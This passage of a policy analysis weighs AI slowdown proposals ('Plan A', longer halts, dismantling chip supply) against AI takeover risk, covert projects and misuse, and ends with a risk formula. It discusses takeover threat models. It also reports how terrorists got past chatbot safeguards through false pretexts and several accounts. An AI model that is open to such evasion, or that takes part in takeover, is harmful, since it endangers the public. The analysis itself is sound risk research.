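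Software scaling would make covert projects more dangerous, because they could copy the better algorithms. Like the regulators in the scenario, Davidson would favour methods that work only at large scale. He would also have the legal projects improve their security and design their software and hardware together, so that the best software ran very inefficiently on anyone else's chips.

He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he argues for starting with software mainly because it keeps options open. Over time, governments would learn whether they could detect breaches quickly and find covert projects. If they started with software and then couldn't make neuralese safe, they could build more chips, though this would take a while. If they started with hardware and then found they couldn't reliably detect breaches, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that people depended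 on.

Kokotajlo also argues from reversibility, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Governments can destroy chips, he says, but can't really uninvent an algorithm, so an AI made more capable by better methods will stay that way. He is right about what is physically possible, but Davidson's argument is about what governments would be willing to do. Plan A would also leave behind some dangerous knowledge, because it lets companies publish methods they aren't allowed to use.

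On the evidence so far, Davidson has the better argument about where to start. His approach delays the most expensive commitment until governments know whether they could reverse it. That advantage would disappear if the new algorithms soon produced AI that people could not read or control, and nobody knows how likely that is. Kokotajlo's position is close to Davidson's. He called software scaling a very reasonable alternative and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms.

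Davidson's other large worry is that if the agreement collapsed, China, having nearly caught up, might win the race that followed. If both sides destroyed their data centres, China would lose most of its gains in computing power but would keep the algorithms and probably its progress in chip technology. He fears a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, which would be a catastrophe even if AI never took over.

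He doesn't think this outweighs the benefits, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination. He remains sympathetic to the plan overall, since he thinks AI progress will have to slow down at some point and the plan is a concrete way to do it. He also accepts that the safety benefits of more computing power might outweigh all the drawbacks he describes, but he would like versions of the plan that better preserve the current balance between the two countries.

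## Misuse of AI while development is slowed

Even if both governments fully complied with the agreement, people could use the AI it allows to do harm. In the 2026 scenario, people worldwide can use expert-level AI from the mid-2030s, and AI stays at about that level for roughly five years. In an unrestrained race, AI might pass that level in less than a year. The slowdown therefore gives terrorists and criminals several more years with expert-level AI, although it also gives everyone else more years to prepare.

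Kokotajlo puts misuse last among his five problems because he expects defenders to have more money and better AI than attackers. He told 80,000 Hours that bioweapons may be an exception, because a single terrorist with a good enough pathogen could do enormous damage, and even much better AI might not be able to stop the pathogen from spreading. He said his answer to misuse was perhaps even less satisfying than his answers to the other four problems, and that this was because misuse is low on his list.

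### How much harm counts

If an engineered pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people would die, but the survivors could probably rebuild. Greenblatt's 7% excludes misuse, and Kokotajlo's 15% probably includes it only if the damage is close to permanent. Plan A could therefore lead to the deadliest event in history, one that neither estimate covers.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores scenarios, based on first impressions, for how likely they are and how likely they would be to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He uses "misuse" broadly, for any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions about AI. He considers war the biggest threat. He thinks a gradual decay of society is more likely than war but less likely to be permanent, unless very destructive weapons become widely available.

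Martin drew on a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the risk from AI among several kinds of catastrophe. Based on the median answers, about 40% of the risk came from war, misuse and other outcomes outside the survey's main takeover scenarios. If the same proportion held under Plan A, Greenblatt's 7% estimate would rise to about 12%, and misuse by terrorists would account for only part of the increase. The respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7.

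More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) about disasters of different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

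The experts thought a disaster that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years was much less likely. Their median forecasts depended on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| AI kills over 10% of humanity by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Plan A fits neither column well, so the difference between the columns is a poor measure of the benefit of a slowdown. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Plan A might look like the slow case in 2030 and much more like the rapid one by 2036, with inspectors and safeguards that the forecasters weren't asked to assume.

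The forecasts also count deaths from every AI-related cause, including AI takeover, so we can't tell from them how much of Kokotajlo's 15% comes from misuse. Even for the smaller disasters, forecasters most often expected infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, and mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

### What people can already do with AI

Some terrorists already use chatbots. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots to help design weapons and plan attacks. In one case, members asked AI how to jump gaps on motorcycles, then practised over holes filled with broken glass and fire. Eighteen died and eight learned to do it.

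Safeguards didn't stop the group. Its members invented innocent reasons for their questions, and because they had accounts with several companies, a refusal or suspension by one of them rarely mattered. The interviews describe safeguards from 2024, and newer ones may work better. The interviews also can't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. The group probably wasn't trying to make biological weapons, although its members didn't rule them out.

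Attackers who use accounts at several companies would be a bigger problem under Plan A, because more companies would offer leading models. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and that they fail independently. Someone who tries three companies has a 14% chance of getting help from at least one. With twenty companies, the chance is 64%. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing warnings about suspicious users, but an attacker would still look for the company with the weakest safeguards.

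Biological weapons require laboratory skill as well as information. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work. The researchers gave some of the 153 participants access to AI models from mid-2025 and let the rest use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks similar to the steps in making a virus. Roughly four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with roughly five in the internet group (6.6%).

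The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, since the range includes more than doubling the chance of success.

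Anthropic found a larger effect in a different kind of test. In its May 2025 trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in response. The two results are compatible, because someone can get much better at planning a project and still fail at the lab work. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said AI's contribution is difficult to measure partly because lab work depends on hands-on skill that people find hard to put into words.

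Newer models may be more useful to people who already have skill and money. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Plan A would let AI advance until it equals the best human experts and then pause, so AI would probably cross that threshold well before the pause.

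Robots could also reduce the need for practical skill. *Five Things* describes ProtoPilot, a system that turns written biological procedures into instructions for laboratory robots. It succeeded in 88% of tests on real equipment, compared with 32% for an earlier method. Its developers tested it on ordinary laboratory work, so the result doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon with it. But a novice in the mid-2030s might be able to have robots do the laboratory work that participants in Hong's trial did by hand.

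None of these results gives a probability of catastrophe. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to get closer to one by turning AI test results into estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave their own estimates for comparison. The report calls for better evidence for its assumptions, which include how many people would try such an attack and how much AI would help them.

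### Publishing the methods without the models

Plan A lets outsiders check how companies train their models but doesn't require companies to publish the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Kokotajlo considers this an important protection. Terrorists could use a model through its developer but couldn't retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

This protects only models whose weights remain secret. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that someone might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Governments can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The only direct reply was about whether publishing discourages research and did not address this objection.

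The objection is strongest if the new techniques work on small computers. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Suppose published methods doubled the efficiency of AI development ten times during the agreement, making it about 1,000 times as efficient. An attacker with a small computer would become twice as efficient if only one of the doublings worked on it, and 32 times as efficient if half of them did. Regulators are supposed to favour methods that need large data centres, but they can't always tell in advance how well a method will work on smaller computers.

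Better chips would add to the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware a university can afford. Inspectors could then no longer enforce the agreement by watching large data centres, because a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to break it.

A pause would also give new open-weight models time to catch up. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a LessWrong post, estimates that they are a few months behind the best private models and that terrorists will be about that far behind too. In a race, those few months might be nearly all the warning defenders get. If the best models stop at expert level for five years, open-weight models could reach the same level years before the pause ends. To prevent this, governments would have to forbid companies from releasing the weights of such models, and they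 could enforce the ban as long as training still required licensed data centres.

Banning open-weight models could concentrate power. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues that these models help prevent such concentration, but need strong defences against misuse. Under Plan A, people would depend on companies and regulators for access to the best AI, and a government could cut off its opponents. The many competing companies would make this harder, but would also give attackers more AI services to ask for help.

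Developers might be able to offer useful models that lack the most dangerous knowledge. *Five Things* reports that Anthropic and AE Studio tested a way to train a model so that its knowledge of virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics sits in separate, removable parts. Removing those parts worked about as well as leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, and the knowledge was harder to train back in than it was with an existing method of making models forget. A company could give the full model to vetted vaccine researchers and the reduced one to everybody else. The method can't help with models that people have already downloaded, and an expert-level AI might work out some of the missing knowledge itself.

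A limited exception to full transparency seems worth the drawbacks. Companies could publish general training and safety methods but show methods that mainly improve dangerous biological abilities only to regulators and vetted outside scientists. This would fit the advice in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* to delay broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI for defence. However, fewer people would check the biological work, and companies might try to get other research classified as dangerous to keep it from competitors.

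### Who benefits from the extra years

Kokotajlo's main answer to misuse is "defensive accelerationism", which means investing heavily in protection so that the world can cope even if terrorists have AI. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether protection improves faster than the attackers' abilities. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.5% in the first year of a ten-year slowdown. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the total risk over the decade would be about 5%. If better defences halved the yearly risk every two years, the total would be under 2%. If the yearly risk instead grew by a fifth each year, the total would be about 12%.

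Vitalik Buterin thinks AI scenarios often underestimate defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario for letting the leading AI become vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He lists technologies already under development that would make a pandemic harder to start. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could reduce the spread of disease in buildings. Continuous testing could alert people within hours of an infection, and other sensors could detect new viruses. He says his argument is stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

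Air filters and ultraviolet light are especially useful because they work against airborne diseases that scientists haven't identified yet. Vaccine developers have to identify the pathogen first, and the vaccine then has to be manufactured and delivered. AI could speed up the design, but billions of people would still need protection before the disease reached them. A ten-year slowdown gives governments time to fit filters and ultraviolet lights in schools, offices and trains before an outbreak, if they are willing to pay for them.

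Monitoring for engineered pathogens is already improving. According to *Five Things*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has analysed more than a trillion fragments of genetic material from wastewater. It can now distinguish signs of a worrying engineered pathogen from harmless traces of biotechnology, such as those left by vaccine factories. This could give health officials an early warning, but it wouldn't prevent the first infections.

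Companies that make DNA to order can sometimes stop an attack earlier by checking whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen. The newsletter describes a proposal to require screening at about 80% of these companies while keeping attackers unsure which ones screen. Secrecy matters because an attacker who chose a company at random would face an 80% chance of screening, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid it completely. A slowdown would give governments time to extend the rule to the rest, including companies abroad.

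The economic boom in Plan A would help pay for all this, but it would also spread dangerous technology. Astral Codex Ten warns that someone could use the methods behind a cancer cure to make a bioweapon or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules). Keeping AI-assisted industry in closely monitored special economic zones would make it hard to misuse an advanced factory in secret, but it would do less to stop an attacker who needs only an ordinary laboratory and good advice.

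Closer surveillance of individuals could help with that, but Martin warns that governments might keep and expand it after the danger has passed. Kokotajlo suggests having an AI search a person's private data for signs of terrorism, report only whether it found any, and then delete itself. His interviewer doubted that this would restrain a president who wanted to become a dictator. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a great deal of data and that he only wants to limit what they can do with it. Without such limits, surveillance that reduces the risk of terrorism could increase the risk of permanent dictatorship.

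Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity, because they can use AI to find flaws in their own software and send a fix to millions of machines almost at once. Criminals would still benefit from old systems that nobody fixes and from people who fall for scams. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These losses would be serious, but the world could recover from them.

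In biology, the extra years probably favour defenders only if governments act before the mid-2030s. If buildings have good air filtration, DNA companies screen their orders and the strongest models remain safeguarded by then, an attacker with expert advice would still have to get past several independent protections. If governments wait until expert-level AI is widely available, attackers could use it immediately, while defenders would still need years to install equipment and agree on rules. SecureBio wants policymakers to start even earlier, by building trusted tests of AI's biological abilities before any model becomes dangerous, so they don't have to invent a response in a crisis.

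## Whether a longer or complete halt would leave less risk

Plan A lets AI advance to the level of top human experts so that it can help solve alignment. Some critics of the plan would stop well before that point and wait decades. That would give researchers more time but less help from AI, and governments would have to keep the agreement for longer.

### What a halt would forbid

Plan S, the indefinite shutdown in the 2026 scenario, isn't meant to be permanent. According to a passage from the scenario quoted in the unofficial *Executive summary*, the best versions of the plan accept that the deal will end one day. Governments would first stop companies from making frontier AI more capable. Development would resume after several years of planning a safer way forward.

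Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much more detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on earlier versions, so the two groups know each other's arguments.

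The draft would ban developers from using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could have more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

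The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

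Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so the coalition would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Regulators wouldn't need to work out whether each new method was dangerous before companies copied it, as they would under Plan A, but they would still need to find researchers working in secret.

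The halt has to start before AI can do most AI research by itself. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. They think their draft agreement would work if governments adopted it now, but might not if governments waited. On Kokotajlo's timeline, AI could be able to do most AI research by itself before the scenario's deal begins in 2029, so a halt starting that year might need stricter rules than the draft contains.

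The proposal does not settle the conditions for ending the halt. It suggests waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project would then develop the technology.

### What people could do with several decades

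The case for such a long halt is strongest if AI can't safely do the hard parts of alignment research. Scher and colleagues think early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. In either case, the system would have to be aligned already, or people would have to get honest work out of a misaligned one. They call relying on AI for this research an irresponsible gamble, and Soares has similar doubts. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

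The world might also become better at handling the technology. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the next hundred years could plausibly bring as much progress towards democracy, stability and peace as Europe has made since 1926. He would feel much better about restarting AI development if the United States and China were by then as friendly as France and Germany are now. The comparison is less comforting than he suggests, because the same hundred years included the Second World War, and a halt would have to last through any similar period before the world could benefit from later progress.

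Others hope that future people will be more intelligent. One commenter wanted to raise the world's average IQ by 45 points, to a score that only about one person in 740 reaches today. He argued that people averaging 45 points below us would probably never have noticed the danger of superintelligence, so people averaging 45 points above us might see solutions that we can't. He compared deciding now to making an irreversible choice while drunk or tired.

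Kokotajlo doubts this would happen soon enough. He thinks it is almost impossible for the whole world to gain 45 points in less than 30 years, and very unlikely even in 60, assuming a ban on AI lasted a century. Most people find the idea strange or abhorrent, so he expects the culture would change only after the first enhanced children had grown up, which makes about 40 years the minimum even if everything else went quickly.

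A small group of exceptionally intelligent researchers might be enough, and could exist earlier. Another participant thinks choosing or editing embryos' genes would very likely raise children's intelligence by two standard deviations in the first generation, and could well raise it by three to six. One researcher expects such methods to work within the next couple of decades. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up, so this would also take around 40 years. Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but the same researcher, who once wrote optimistically about editing adults' genes, now thinks it would need major breakthroughs.

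Kokotajlo also questions whether more intelligence would make people more careful. Many of the people racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already highly intelligent, and enhanced people might just race faster. The commenter replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the racers. Both are guessing, and the effect would depend partly on whether a ban on capability research was in force. Enhanced researchers would have more reason to work on alignment while the ban held, but they could make the new race much faster if it failed.

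Kokotajlo thinks that enhancement is one of several ways to prepare, and perhaps not the best. Governments could make developers prove that their systems are safe, and reliable lie detectors might make agreements easier to enforce. Neither requires waiting for a new generation, although the lie detectors may depend on AI more capable than a halt would allow.

### Why a halt might gain little

According to the 2026 scenario, even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" (*Executive summary*), and another dangerous race would probably follow. If an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 30% chance of lasting the 40 years that human enhancement might take.

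A halt that ended early would probably have achieved less than a slowdown of the same length. After five years of Plan A, researchers would have studied systems near expert level and used them for some safety work, whereas under Plan S they would still have only the AI that existed when the halt began. They would have had time to think and to improve their institutions, but when the race resumed they still wouldn't know anything that they could learn only from stronger AI.

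Some capability research might also continue unpublished. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one critic of pauses expects companies to keep making current models cheaper and academics to keep working privately until the restrictions end. They would then publish years of work at once, and safety measures designed during the halt would have to work despite the sudden jump in capabilities. The draft agreement bans the research itself to prevent this, but a ban on publication alone would make the jump larger.

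Secret projects could put pressure on governments to end a halt even if every public project complied. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger that a covert project succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader could abandon the agreement because of a false report of a covert project. The longer the halt lasts, the more often someone will have to assess such reports correctly.

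Plan S is unstable, but it has the advantage that stopping is simpler than managing progress. Regulators under Plan A have to judge a long series of safety cases while companies build stronger systems. Under Plan S, they can refuse almost everything for the first few years, so they are less likely to approve a dangerous system by mistake.

A very cautious Plan A could look much like a Plan S that allowed limited progress. One of the scenario's authors told a sceptic that if safeguards couldn't contain expert-level AI, Plan A would have to pause at a lower level where they could.

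### Restricting computing power for 15 to 30 years

A participant in the LessWrong discussion prefers either a version of Plan S lasting more than 25 years or an intermediate option he calls "Plan A*". This would keep much of Plan A, but governments would tightly restrict the supply of computing power instead of building huge numbers of data centres and holding back algorithms. Algorithms would still improve slowly, because researchers would have few chips for experiments. He thinks in many cases this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

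The idea is close to what Davidson calls software scaling. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors accepts that limiting computing power would address Davidson's worry about the compute overhang. The same author adds that governments could enforce such a limit more easily than Plan A's restrictions on algorithms.

Whether a halt would last 15 years depends on how much algorithmic research needs large computers. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would be about 14 million times as efficient after 15 years, and a small cluster could do the work of an enormous one. If the chip shortage halved the pace, so that each threefold gain took two years, methods would still become about 3,800 times as efficient. At a tenth of the usual pace, the gain would be only about fivefold. The participant who thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computing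 power would expect a result close to the fivefold gain.

One reader of the scenario, by contrast, thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres can't prevent this. He would prefer to dissolve the AI companies and make it illegal to fund or train AI researchers. Even if only the US and Chinese governments had the method and kept it secret, he would put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. If he is right, Plan A* and Plan A are both inadequate, and a halt that also stopped research would be better.

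According to *Executive summary*, Larsen thinks Plan A's large build-up of chips is a good idea only if three conditions hold: advancing quickly brings large benefits (for example, because covert projects are a serious concern), verification is reliable, and governments can be relied on to destroy the data centres if the deal breaks down. If these conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be about half. Davidson's doubts about governments' willingness to destroy data centres therefore count in favour of Plan A*, even for someone who accepts the rest of Plan A.

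### Dismantling the chip supply chain

A halt that leaves existing chips in place could end very quickly. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke out of their agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could intervene. They estimate that removing the chips and the industry that makes them would lengthen the time a country needs to do this to a decade or more. Their agreement keeps both so that people can go on using current AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to stop a breakout.

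Another participant in the LessWrong discussion would accept that drawback. He argues that governments with enough political will for Plan A could destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment used to build those machines. The expert teams would disperse, and much of their shared knowledge would be lost. Governments would then only have to make sure that nobody rebuilt the factories, which he thinks is far easier than controlling algorithms.

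If the agreement later collapsed, he expects that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. They would have no stock of computing power to draw on, and governments could use those years to restore the agreement. This is the most direct answer to the compute overhang, because governments would have destroyed the data centres at the start, while they were still cooperating, instead of relying on a frightened government to destroy valuable data centres during a crisis.

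China's experience somewhat supports his estimate. A reader in the same discussion says China has been trying to build an extreme ultraviolet machine since roughly 2019. He quotes a press report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, completed a prototype in China in 2025. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and the government hoped it would by 2028. One critical part of the industry would then have taken about nine years. Countries that had already built the whole industry might be faster, especially in the first decade or two while many of the engineers were still alive. A country that had secretly kept its machines would be faster still.

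Destroying only the existing chips would achieve much less. One commenter noticed that the scenario's Plan S lets chip factories expand and research on better chips continue. He warned that a new race after several decades could be much faster than today's, which might make Plan S worse than no halt. He would reduce the number of factories and ban research on more efficient chips. The stock of hidden chips should also shrink over time, as chips wear out, owners sell them to buy-back programmes, and people who know about secret sites change their minds or talk.

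Dismantling would be expensive, which could make the agreement harder to keep. The advocate of dismantling expects a huge stock market crash but little damage outside the AI industry. Another reader thinks that shutting down the advanced machines would push new technology back to roughly its 2005 level, affecting all computers. If that reader is right, every government in the agreement would have a strong economic reason to rebuild, and voters would notice the cost long before any benefit.

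Kokotajlo considers the proposal plausibly as good as Plan A, or better, but he worries about covert projects. A secret stock of 100,000 AI chips would matter little under Plan A, but it might be the largest in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. He imagines a project with such a stock in 2040, while governments are still arguing about how to restart AI. Since 2030, the project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years later.

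The advocate answered that the United States and China probably wouldn't try this in a world where people were frightened enough to destroy the chip industry. If either did, he put the chance of espionage uncovering the project at more than 70%, and he expected other countries to bomb it. He also thought most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so the project might run out of working hardware. Even if the project built a smarter AI, that AI would have no robot industry or large data centres to seize. It would have to build its power visibly, unless it was intelligent enough to create an army in a basement.

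If a fifth of the project's chips wore out each year and it couldn't replace them, only about 11,000 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years. That loss would cancel nearly all of a tenfold gain in efficiency, but a hundredfold gain would still leave the project about 11 times as capable as when it began. The project could make its supply last longer by storing some chips unused, but it would then progress more slowly in the early years.

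The espionage estimate is less reassuring. According to a passage from the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site, a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of victory under Plan A because it would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough. If espionage missed 30% of covert projects after dismantling, one that stayed hidden would need only a one-in-three chance of advancing fast enough to bring the overall chance of victory to 10%. Kokotajlo doesn't think it is obvious which plan would do better. A covert project would at least have less published research to copy if the halt also banned work on algorithms.

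### How hard alignment is and how long agreements last

A long halt leaves less risk than Plan A if alignment is so hard that a completed Plan A would probably fail, and if governments can keep an agreement for several decades. We can roughly estimate how hard alignment would have to be and how durable the agreement would have to be. Suppose Plan A takes ten years and a halt takes forty, both agreements have the same yearly chance of collapse, and any lasting collapse ends in catastrophe. To favour the halt as much as possible, suppose also that a completed halt always ends well.

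The table shows the minimum chance of ending well that would make a completed Plan A the safer choice. The last column assumes that governments have dismantled the chip industry and that half of all collapses are repaired before anyone can rebuild the industry.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Halt is safer if a completed Plan A would succeed less often than | The same, with the chip industry dismantled |
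|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 90% |
| 3% | 40% | 74% |
| 6.3% | 14% | 53% |

With Greenblatt's 7% takeover risk, a completed slowdown would avoid takeover 93% of the time. That makes Plan A safer in every row, even against a halt that never fails once completed. Someone who shares Soares's pessimism and gives a completed Plan A a 20% chance of avoiding takeover would prefer the forty-year halt if it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year. At 6.3% a year, they would prefer the halt only if governments had also dismantled the chip industry.

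The last column matters most for people between those views. Someone who gives a completed Plan A a 60% chance of success and expects a 3% yearly risk of collapse should prefer a halt with dismantling to Plan A, and Plan A to an ordinary halt. Their choice would depend on whether rebuilding really takes 10 to 20 years, and on whether countries that had just abandoned one agreement could negotiate another in that time.

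The calculation leaves out factors that could favor either plan. Plan A's collapse might be more dangerous than assumed because of the compute overhang, or less dangerous because of the alignment research already done. A halt might need to last only 20 years, or researchers might make little progress in all 40. But the calculation already assumes a perfect halt, and any imperfection would strengthen the case for Plan A. People who are optimistic about AI-assisted alignment therefore have little reason to wait for decades unless they expect agreements to be extraordinarily stable.

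Governments that begin with a halt can still switch to Plan A if they learn that stronger AI would be safe and useful. They would have fewer years of cooperation left, though, and would first have to rebuild anything they had dismantled. Switching from Plan A to a halt would mean taking expert-level AI and vast data centres away from people who had come to depend on them.

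## How the parts add up, and why totals differ

Residual risk depends on how likely the agreement is to collapse, how dangerous AI would be if it did or didn't, and how much lasting damage people could do with the AI it allows. A short formula combines these parts:

R = 1 − (1 − [b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂])(1 − m)

R is the residual risk, and b is the chance that the agreement collapses before researchers finish their safety work. r₁ is the chance of AI takeover after a collapse, and r₂ is the chance of AI takeover if the agreement holds. m is the chance that people misuse AI and cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

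The expression in square brackets is the overall takeover risk, the average of r₁ and r₂ weighted by how likely a collapse is. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of avoiding takeover. Multiplying that by 1 − m gives the chance of avoiding both takeover and disastrous misuse, and R is 1 minus that result.

The formula and its numbers are only illustrations. None of the authors discussed here has published this model. The model leaves out dictatorship and world war, which Kokotajlo's 15% presumably includes.

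### Four sets of assumptions

| Assumptions | b | r₁ | r₂ | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement may collapse | 25% | 40% | 5% | 1% | R is about 15% |
| The agreement is certain to hold | 0% | 40% | 5% | 1% | R is about 6% |
| Alignment is very hard | 25% | 95% | 80% | – | Takeover risk is about 84% |
| Default risk is only 10% | 30% | 40% | 2% | – | Takeover risk is about 13% |

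If the agreement has a 25% chance of collapsing, and the takeover risk is 40% if it collapses and 5% if it holds, the overall takeover risk is 13.75%. That leaves an 86.25% chance of avoiding takeover and about an 85.4% chance of avoiding both takeover and misuse, so R is 14.6%. Nearly three quarters of the takeover risk comes from cases where the agreement collapses.

If the agreement is certain to hold and nothing else changes, R falls to about 6%. The same person, with the same beliefs about AI, could therefore give either answer, depending on whether the question allows for the agreement collapsing. The gap between the two answers is close to the gap between Greenblatt's 7% and the 15% that Rodriguez and Cox report for Kokotajlo, though this doesn't prove that collapse explains the difference between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt.

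The result is sensitive to b. If the chance of collapse were 48%, the figure Friedman reports for collapse or serious impairment, R would be about 23%.

When alignment is very hard, even a perfect agreement doesn't help much. Takeover risk is 84% if the agreement has a one-in-four chance of collapsing and 80% if it has none. Someone who thinks alignment is this hard could accept all of the plan's claims about inspections and still expect the plan to fail.

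The last row is for someone who thinks the default risk, the chance of takeover without any slowdown, is only 10%. For this person, a slowdown that holds lowers the risk to 2%, but one that collapses raises it to 40% because of the compute overhang. With a 30% chance of collapse, the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit, so the slowdown raises the total risk of takeover from 10% to about 13%.

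If r₁ is higher than the default risk, d, a slowdown reduces takeover risk only when the chance of collapse, b, is less than (d − r₂) / (r₁ − r₂). With a default risk of 10%, b would have to be below 21%. Someone who puts the default risk at 50% and accepts the same r₁ of 40% would favour the slowdown however likely it was to collapse, because even a failed agreement would leave less risk than no agreement. If they thought the overhang would raise r₁ to 90%, and r₂ was 5%, the slowdown would still reduce the risk as long as b was below about 53%.

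### Which disagreement matters to whom

Halving one number at a time shows where each person's risk comes from.

| Assumptions | Takeover risk | With b halved | With r₁ halved | With r₂ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement may collapse | 14% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Alignment is very hard | 84% | 82% | 72% | 54% |
| Default risk is only 10% | 13% | 8% | 7% | 13% |

People who expect alignment to succeed under a lasting agreement should care most about whether the agreement lasts and what happens if it doesn't. In their view, a better way to settle disputes between governments could reduce the risk more than a better alignment method. People who think alignment is very hard would expect a better alignment method to help more, because most of the risk they expect remains even if governments cooperate perfectly.

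Those pessimists may still see some value in the plan because, as Soares suggests, it might lead to a shutdown. That possibility would lower r₂. For example, if a quarter of the agreements that hold led to a shutdown, and a shutdown halved the remaining risk from 80% to 40%, r₂ would fall to 70% and the takeover risk would fall from 84% to 76%.

For the person with a low default risk, halving either b or r₁ would bring the total below 10%, so the slowdown would help again. Halving r₂ would make almost no difference. Progress in alignment research is therefore unlikely to change this person's mind about the plan, but they might support it if engineers made the overhang less dangerous.

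Misuse matters less in all these cases. If m were 5% instead of 1%, R would rise from about 15% to 18% in the case where the agreement may collapse. For someone who already expects an 84% chance of takeover, a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse would add less than one percentage point.

Disagreements about these inputs can be hard to spot because people can find the plan coherent without accepting the inputs. Andy Masley, an early reviewer quoted by thezvi, said he was completely agnostic about how difficult alignment is and how advanced AI would affect the economy. He was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the plan's conclusions once he granted its assumptions.

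### Why the parts aren't independent

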